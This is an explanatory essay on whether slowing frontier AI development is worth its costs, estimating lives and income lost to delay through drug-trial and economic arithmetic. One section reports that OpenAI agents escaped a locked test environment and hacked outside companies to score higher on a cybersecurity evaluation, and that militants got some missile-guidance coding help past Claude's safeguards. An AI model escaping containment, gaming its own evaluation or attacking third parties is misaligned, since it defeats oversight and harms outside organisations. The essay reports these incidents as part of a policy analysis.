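# The case against slowing AI development, weighed against its security risks

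## What slowing AI would mean, and what is weighed against it

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. A pause is a slowdown in which improvement stops for a time. In the case for pace, opponents of slowing argue that it would sacrifice medical advances, income and national advantage, and that these losses would outweigh the risks avoided. Critics of this argument answer that more capable systems raise the danger of cyberattacks, biological weapons and people losing control of the systems, and that safeguards cannot keep up at the present speed.

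The two camps share more than the tone of the debate suggests, and disagree mostly about how much good a slowdown would delay and how much harm it would prevent. President Donald Trump, who refuses a slowdown, told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants development to slow down, but he also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

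### Frontier models and scaling

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. Newer models keep overtaking older ones, which makes the category hard to write into law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a discussion draft in the US Congress that avoids this problem by placing duties on companies it classes as large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenues.

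Developers build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a program processes an enormous body of text and computer code and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. Pretraining takes the most time and money of any stage and gives the model its foundational capabilities (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to use tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent is a system that uses such tools to pursue a task over many steps.

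There is a standard measure of how good the predictions are, called perplexity. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Scaling, which means using more compute (chips, data centres and electricity), more data and more research effort, lowers perplexity. Each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. But predicting text about everything better requires more than grammar. A model is better at predicting the last line of a proof or the output of a program if its parameters capture some of the mathematics or logic. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regards perplexity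 as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, though it would use the measure only alongside other tests.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that over four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The gains in coding feed back into AI development, because once models help build their successors, research effort grows with compute. Amodei believes this recursive self-improvement has been the main cause of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026.

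### One capability, several users

Pretraining doesn't target a particular profession. A hospital can use a frontier model to compare a patient's record with the medical literature, and a software firm can use the same model to search a million lines of code for a mistake that would let an intruder in. The firm can then repair the mistake, but an attacker can use the same skill to find it and break in. Capabilities that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders list treatments for disease, new businesses and defence against cyber threats as products of one technology, and give them as reasons to keep building smarter AI.

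An example of the harmful side of dual use comes from northern Yemen, where militants used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles, according to a Washington Post investigation that Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* summarises. Safeguards stopped many of their requests, but some got through. After a guided rocket failed in a test, the group asked the model to help find out why. They did not succeed in developing the weapons, so their uplift (what a person can achieve with an AI system beyond what other available tools allow) is hard to judge. However, they were largely asking for help with programming and fault-finding, which ordinary engineers also pay for.

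### Opponents who adapt

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, proposes in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* that the AI industry should define success as airlines do, by flights running on time and years without a crash. The standard is attractive, but aircraft makers deal mainly with weather, worn parts and human error, and a crack in a wing doesn't change how it spreads in response to inspections.

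A security-critical domain is a field in which an opponent may exploit a failure and the harm can be large, such as cyber security, biosecurity, defence or critical infrastructure. Opponents in these fields study the safeguards and adapt. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests. That failure rate might be tolerable if failures occurred at random, as they do with most products, but someone who wants a failure can keep asking until one occurs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower, because a developer who notices the pattern can close the account, or higher, because an opponent can learn from each refusal.

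Another month of testing makes an aircraft safer because the dangers don't change in the meantime, but in a security-critical domain attackers can use that month too. Heath Mullins of the security firm ExtraHop argues in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* that organisations have not had time to build defences against attacks at machine speed, and that a slower frontier would give them some. Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security objects in the same article that slowing the next generation of models would not solve the problems with agents that already work with real credentials on real systems. Both can be right, because a delay would hold back attackers' next tools but leave them the ones they have now.

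The opponent can also be an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When a system may try to defeat its own evaluation, testing it is more like a security problem than an aircraft inspection.

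### Four things that "slowing" can mean

In the strict sense, slowing AI means slowing the growth of frontier capability. In public debate, the term also covers measures that hold back the use of frontier models while letting capability keep growing. To illustrate the difference, suppose a company finishes model A in January and plans to train a better model, B, from February to August. A research hospital wants to use A to search for new antibiotics and expects B to do the job better.

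**Halting training** is what most people mean by a pause. The best-known proposal, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) clarified that the proposal was not meant to ban other AI research or systems already on the market. Under such a halt, the hospital uses A all year and gets B the following February instead of in August. It loses whatever benefit B would have added over A in those six months.

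**Limiting the rate of capability growth** lets training continue but makes progress more gradual. Amodei calls this pacing and says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made much the same point in a social media post quoted by AP, saying that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The baseline is the speed that companies would otherwise have reached, so a paced industry could still move faster than it did in 2025. In the invented case, B might come in October rather than August, and its successors would fall further behind the original schedule for as long as the limit lasted, so the hospital would give up little at first and more later.

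With **delayed release**, the company has A in January but doesn't release it until July, while testers examine it. The hospital immediately loses all use of A for six months. The frontier may not slow at all, because the company can use A internally to help build B. This possibility explains why Amodei wants risk assessments before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one, as UA.News reports.

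**Restricting access** delays a model's benefits for some users instead of for everyone. Under staged access, the developer releases a model, or its riskiest functions, to selected users before the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A large research hospital would probably be selected and lose nothing, while a small clinic, or a start-up with a better idea for an antibiotic, would have to wait. Staged access requires the developer to control who can use the model, so it cannot work for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

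### From the 2023 letter to the refusal of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published its letter on 22 March 2023 and has collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Amodei and Altman did not sign, and AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter ignored present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express. In 2025 a second letter from the institute sought a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and drew more than 50,000 signatories (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). A week after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers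 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump rejected the idea a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His main reason was competition with China, according to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), who also cites a Congress too divided to act. In November Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no specifics (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*). On 30 November Anthropic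 and OpenAI both published new proposals for limits (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### The five quantities

Whether any form of slowing AI does more good than harm depends on five quantities: lives, income, the risk of misuse or loss of control, position relative to rivals, and the safety gained from extra time. The following sections estimate how one month of delay would affect each.

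One month of delay means that frontier capability at every later date is where it would otherwise have been a month earlier. This is different from a month without training. If capability grows a quarter more slowly than it otherwise would for four months, the frontier ends up one month behind. A company that pauses one activity and continues the rest may lose much less time than the pause lasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pretraining run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and he thinks his model's estimate is only slightly too low.

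Slowing AI could lead to deaths by delaying treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a cure arrives a month later than it could have, the people it would have saved in that month die. How many die depends on how much frontier AI, rather than clinical trials or hospital budgets, determines when the cure arrives. Slowing AI would also mean losing the income that better models would have generated in the meantime. This loss is similarly hard to estimate, because firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool and may not have made full use of the old one.

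Estimates of the third quantity differ the most. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those of July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Trump dismisses predictions of disaster altogether. Position is usually measured by the lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's judgement that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a one-month delay that affected only the Americans would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the longest leads.

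A rough inequality connects the five. Delay by a month is worthwhile if

R × s > L + Y + P

where R is the harm to expect from misuse and loss of control, s is the share of that harm which a month of extra safety work removes, and L, Y and P are the losses in lives, income and position. Someone has to put all of them on one scale first, which is a moral choice as much as a calculation. The inequality also leaves out the value of merely postponing a disaster, which is real for those who would live a month longer.

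A large risk alone doesn't justify delay, because the left-hand side is a product. If s is zero, waiting only postpones the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and isn't a fixed probability of disaster, as people used to imagine. On this view, s can be well above zero. It can also change over time. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, since that year's models were too weak to show the deception or the cyberattacks that researchers would have wanted to study. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting a model's behaviour to match what its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland, whose group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, doubts that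 a year or two would be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

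## Medicine: how a delay would cost lives

Slower progress at the frontier leads to more deaths if it delays a lifesaving treatment. But before a better model can help patients, someone has to use it to form a hypothesis about a disease, turn the hypothesis into a drug candidate, test the candidate in cells and animals and then in three phases of human trials, win a regulator's approval, and get health systems to pay. AI has shortened the first two steps considerably, but it has so far done little to speed up the human trials, which take most of the time.

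### From a better model to a patient

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity helps drive the disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter the compound until it is potent enough, reaches the right tissue and shows no obvious toxicity. The version they choose to develop is the candidate. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI both to find targets and to design molecules, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. That would save 17 to 35 months per drug. The comparison is the company's own, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* urges caution about a similar figure for Insilico's best-known drug for that reason.

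Tests in cells and animals come next. Software can predict some kinds of toxicity and help chemists avoid a few compounds that would fail, but researchers still have to give the drug to rats for weeks or months to learn what it does to the liver.

Then come the trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces the figures that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives for each phase:

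| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6 to 7% chance of getting through phase 3. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, regulators approve around 12% of candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades. The two figures probably cover different sets of drugs, but by either one, roughly nine in ten candidates fail, mostly in phases 2 and 3, when researchers find out whether the drug works.

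Insilico's drug rentosertib shows why the last phase is slow. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Each patient in the phase 3 trial takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks so that researchers can measure how much lung function declines over that time, and computers can't shorten that wait. The researchers also have to recruit 320 patients at 47 sites in China. Dosing began in September 2026, and the study should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). That is more than three years, about twice as long as Insilico took to get from a target to a candidate.

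Some companies hope to replace part of the waiting with simulation. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials in July 2026, before the results came out, and has been right in five of six. That is promising, but the sample is small, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in nine. Its one miss was a Novartis drug that it expected to work but that failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes. An error like that would hurt people if a simulation replaced the trial. Michael Levitt, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms and proteins but not for patients. Investors seem to agree. Although annual investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, the consultancy McKinsey found that the money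 goes mainly to molecule design, where the technology works best, and less to bottlenecks such as long trials.

Regulators can speed up some of this. In the autumn of 2026, US health officials announced measures to shorten drug trials, which would help whether or not AI models improve. Approved drugs also have to reach patients before they can save lives. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although cheap antibiotics cure most cases.

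### How much of a delay gets through

If a six-month delay at the frontier means a drug candidate is ready in July instead of January, and its trials take eight years either way, its approval also comes six months later. Long trials delay the loss of life but don't reduce it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. If the design had taken a month longer, the vaccine would probably have come about a month later.

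A slowdown delays a drug candidate less if the candidate would have had to wait for a trial anyway. Suppose hospitals can start 100 trials of a certain kind each year, and 300 candidates are already waiting. If a slowdown holds back the new candidates that better AI models would have added to the queue for six months, hospitals still run as many trials, and patients lose only to the extent that the new candidates would have been better than the drugs tested in their place. The delay is also shorter if researchers can find the same candidate with an older model, or if they work faster afterwards and catch up.

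The death toll from a delay could be higher if the next model would have shortened clinical trials, for example by finding suitable patients in hospital records. Holding that model back would then delay every drug already in the pipeline as well as the new ones.

### The arithmetic

The loss in lives, L, is a product of four numbers:

L = D × t × m × q

Here D is the number of deaths per day, about 170,000 worldwide, and t is the delay in days. The share of deaths that the new medicine would prevent is m, and q is the share of the model's delay that reaches patients. As an illustration, take a delay of six months, a medicine that would prevent 5% of deaths, and a half of the delay reaching patients:

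170,000 × 182.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78 million

One month of delay on the same assumptions costs about 129,000 lives. The first two numbers are solid, but nobody knows m or q, and the result is only as good as the guesses. For a delay of six months:

| Share of deaths prevented (m) | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,000 | 155,000 | 310,000 |
| 5% | 155,000 | 776,000 | 1.55 million |
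| 20% | 620,000 | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |

The largest figure is 200 times the smallest. An m of 5% means preventing about 3.1 million deaths a year. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so to reach 5%, a cancer drug would have to prevent about three in ten cancer deaths worldwide, including in countries where many patients never see an oncologist. No single drug comes close. But a slowdown would delay many future medicines, and m then stands for the share of deaths they would prevent together, which could be much larger.

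The formula counts every death equally, so a medicine that gives a child seventy more years counts the same as one that gives a ninety-year-old six more months. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model counts life expectancy instead. The formula also sets an upper limit on deaths from a delay. About 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate, so the figure of a billion premature deaths from a ten-year pause, which has come up in online debate, is too high even if AI would have abolished death on the first day.

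The argument for a large m starts from the number of researchers. Tens of thousands of leading biomedical scientists work on the major diseases, and many useful problems have nobody working on them. If AI systems could do everything these scientists do, developers could run enough copies to do the work of hundreds of millions of scientists. Cures otherwise expected in 2200 could then arrive within years of such systems being built. Opponents of the 2023 pause letter made this point on behalf of people with terminal illnesses, who cannot wait for a moratorium to end.

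A thousand times as many researchers would not make medicine advance a thousand times faster, because they would soon be waiting for the same cell cultures and patients. People usually answer that so many researchers would also find ways around these bottlenecks, such as better factories or tests reliable enough to replace some trials. That may be right in the long run, but in the short run the trial phases alone take about two to seven years in total, on the FDA's figures. Amodei hopes that most major diseases will be cured within five to ten years. For that to happen in five, many of the cures would have to enter human trials almost immediately, or the trials would have to change. Even some people who expect AI to bring centuries of medical progress want to slow down, because a catastrophe could take away the cures along with everything else.

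### What a large trial of AI found

The best evidence that AI already improves care comes from breast screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, a commercial AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Two radiologists then read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

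With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. False positives did not rise significantly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Its expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, since screening can also find tumours that would never have caused any trouble.

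For this reason the final analysis compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases instead of 93 in groups of about 53,000. This met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance. The 12% reduction reported in headlines was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points.

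MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It did not measure deaths, so although catching more cancers early should save lives, the number is unknown. The software scores an image in moments, but establishing its modest benefit took a trial of about 100,000 women. After the first 80,033, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not yet statistically significant, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

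### Drugs that AI helped to design

By the autumn of 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This category is loose, because AI may have found the target, designed the molecule, predicted its behaviour, or done all three.

Rentosertib has one of the better claims to being an AI-designed drug. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico's software identified a protein, TNIK, as a cause of scarring and then generated a molecule to block it, all in roughly 18 months. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, researchers ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, at 22 sites in China. They randomly assigned 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They measured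 forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*). Rates of side effects were similar in all groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

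A difference of almost 120 mL is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could greatly shift a group's average, and 12 weeks is short. The phase 3 trial will be more than four times as large, and each patient will take part for more than four times as long. If it succeeds, rentosertib could extend lives.

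Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the immune skin disease psoriasis, is further along. The drugmaker Takeda tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 adults in 21 countries (ChemXplore's *Takeda’s Zasocitinib*). After 16 weeks, 71.4% of patients taking it in one trial and 69.2% in the other had clear or almost clear skin. The rates were 11 to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an existing pill (Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*). More than nine in ten patients who responded and stayed on treatment kept the benefit to week 60. On zasocitinib, 62.1% of patients had side effects, compared with 46.9% on placebo.

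These are strong results from large trials. It is less certain how much credit AI deserves for them, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the molecule, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. The drug matters little to an estimate of lives lost to delay, because psoriasis seldom kills, but better skin is still a real benefit.

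Individual drugs can succeed by luck, so success rates across many of them are more informative. A peer-reviewed analysis from 2024, which City News Service summarises, found that 80 to 90% of molecules from AI-focused biotech companies passed phase 1, well above the industry average. In phase 2 the rate was 40%, about the same as for conventional drugs. One possible explanation is that AI is good at designing molecules that people tolerate but less good at choosing targets that matter in the disease. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports newer and more favourable figures, with 45% of these companies' drugs advancing from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. The two sources give similar phase 2 rates for AI and differ mostly on how well conventional drugs do. Both comparisons rest on few drugs.

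The number of additional drugs depends heavily on which baseline is right. If phase 1 success rises from 70% to 85% and nothing else changes, the same number of candidates yields about 20% more approved drugs. If phase 2 success rises from 29% to 45%, the increase is over 50%. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, has good reason to claim a phase 2 gain, but he told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials.

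### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

All of these drugs began with systems that companies built for chemistry and biology. In September 2026 Anthropic offered evidence that a general model could make discoveries too. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

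The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 of them searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these down to the 20 most interesting. Anthropic said in a statement that this kind of analysis might take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to a CNN report republished by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeats of about 200 DNA letters each, next to a partner gene, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They then found in laboratory tests that the virus copies the repeats into large amounts of RNA when it infects a cell.

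Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had found the same thing. He had worked on the system for years without publishing. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told the Turkish agency Anadolu that Claude could also read parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages, and that both findings involve the same genes in the same viruses (Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026)).

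Mestre does not claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence to the contrary. Mestre thinks it more plausible that people steered the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The agents received a narrow question and a dataset that experts had already prepared. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point about the team. Four of its six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit. He thinks it was a real change that they judged for themselves what was interesting in the data instead of carrying out a set analysis.

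Anthropic has also narrowed its claim of novelty. It acknowledges that earlier research identified the enzyme, and claims as new only the repeats beside it and the idea that the enzyme and repeats form a system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. No experiment has shown that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

In judging the harm a delay would do, how much sooner the finding arrived matters more than who deserves credit for it. If Mestre is right that he already had it, the world would have learned of it when he published, and Claude might have brought it forward by a matter of months. If he is wrong, Claude may have saved years, though only on the first step of the research. Sudre says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. That work now requires slow laboratory experiments, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College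 London thinks robots are not close to taking them over.

### Would a frontier slowdown reach medicine at all?

Slowing frontier models would not stop Swedish hospitals from using their mammography software, nor would it halt rentosertib's phase 3 trial or Takeda's application for zasocitinib. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gets its strength from specialised data that scientists collected over decades. On this evidence, a government could slow general models without slowing medical AI, and so keep most of the benefits that trials have demonstrated so far. It would still have to decide which specialised biology models to slow, since some could help to design a pathogen as well as a drug.

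Opponents of a slowdown reply that trial results reflect earlier technology. Rentosertib had produced its phase 2a results by 2024, so those results don't show what the models of 2026 will do for drugs that reach patients in the 2030s. General models can be used for research itself, and they can help with any disease. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a study in which Stanford University researchers had thousands of AI agents read and catalogue about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. The researchers say this work could take human teams years. The agents found that drugs did better in past trials if their targets were concentrated in particular types of cell and had genes that behaved like an on-off switch. Such drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets.

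If that pattern holds for new drugs, it would help at the step where most candidates fail. Companies that chose better targets would run fewer hopeless trials, leaving more of the scarce trial places for drugs that work. But a pattern in old data may not hold in new cases, and the Stanford team says its findings still need laboratory experiments and human trials. The agents also proposed a lung cancer drug aimed at a protein called B7-H3. An established company pursued the same broad strategy, and its drug later received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review. This suggests the agents' idea was sensible, though a drug with that designation can still fail to win approval.

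Another consideration for the reply is that researchers have barely begun to use the models they already have. If training halted, they would keep Claude and the agents at Stanford, and would lose only what the next models could add.

No trial has measured how much that is. If the next models only find leads somewhat faster, the medicines they add might prevent one death in a thousand. With half of the delay reaching patients, a one-month delay would then lead to about 2,600 more deaths. If the models can do the work of hundreds of millions of scientists and find ways around the bottlenecks, the medicines might prevent half of deaths and nearly all of the delay might reach patients. A one-month delay would then lead to about 2.6 million more deaths.

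## The economy: how a delay would cost income

Estimates of the income that AI will add differ by a factor of about thirty. That range is narrower than the one for lives saved, but a slowdown looks cheap at the low end and ruinous at the high end.

A better model can raise output in two ways. It cuts the cost of existing tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding a fault in a program, so the same workers and equipment produce more. It may also speed up the research that leads to later growth. Cheaper tasks raise income once, but faster research can keep raising it every year. The most dramatic forecasts depend on this faster research.

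### From cheaper tasks to national output

For the first of these effects, economists use an approximation based on a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

The share weights each task by what the economy spends on it. If tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods for 2% less, or about 2% more goods for the same money.

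Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put numbers into this formula in 2024. He estimated that over ten years AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

That gain is for the whole decade, and amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu thought that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks, but that firms could profitably use it for only about a quarter of those within ten years. He based his cost saving on early experiments with call-centre workers and writers, in which AI raised productivity by 27% on average. Labour makes up only a little over half of costs, so the overall saving was 14.4%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he expected smaller gains in complex work because the experiments had mostly tested tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

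*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the formula with newer experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People working with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year's models cut the time per task by a further 8%. By the middle of the decade, on this trend, people with AI would be 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175.1%. With 19.9% of tasks affected and labour at 57% of costs, the formula gives

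0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or about 20%

This is thirty times Acemoglu's figure. The larger share of tasks accounts for a factor of about four, because the update assumes that firms will use AI wherever it can help, not just where it is soon profitable. The larger cost saving accounts for the remaining factor of seven, but part of that factor is doubtful. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the time, so the labour saving is 64%. Using 175.1% instead implies that AI makes these tasks almost free, since 1.751 × 0.57 is almost 1. With 64%, the total gain falls to about 7%.

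Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 but also estimated a gain near 7%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts their estimate at 0.7 percentage points a year. None of these figures includes the effect of faster research.

### What a year of delay costs

A delay moves these gains to a later date. If AI adds a little to output every year for ten years, and the whole process starts a year late, output stays slightly lower than it would have been until the late path catches up. Added together, the losses equal one year of the final gain:

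lost income ≈ annual output × final gain × years of delay

For an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, and leaving out all other growth, the losses are:

| Estimate | Gain after ten years | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss from a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $200 billion | $17 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 7% | $2.1 trillion | $175 billion |
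| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | $6 trillion | $500 billion |

A one-year delay would cost the average American about $60 a year for a decade on the lowest estimate and about $1,750 a year on the highest.

The table overstates the cost of slowing the frontier, because firms would keep the models they already have and could keep learning to use them. If productivity stayed at the 1.81 times that people reached with 2025 models, the calculation behind the 20% would still give a gain of about 9%. A frontier slowdown would then postpone only the other 11 percentage points, and a one-year delay would cost a little over $3 trillion instead of $6 trillion. The slowdown would take away almost none of the gain Acemoglu estimated, because he based his estimate on experiments with models that are now several generations old.

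### Weak links

Suppose a software update takes ten days, four for writing the code and six for reviewing, testing and approving it. If AI wrote the code instantly, the update would still take six days, so the team could release at most two-thirds more updates than before. Economists call the steps that limit the whole process weak links.

Jones and Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity, and that those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. Output would then multiply by

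(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, tasks are like the parts of a car, where extra wheels can't replace a missing engine. When it reaches one, no single task is essential, and the formula gives unlimited output.

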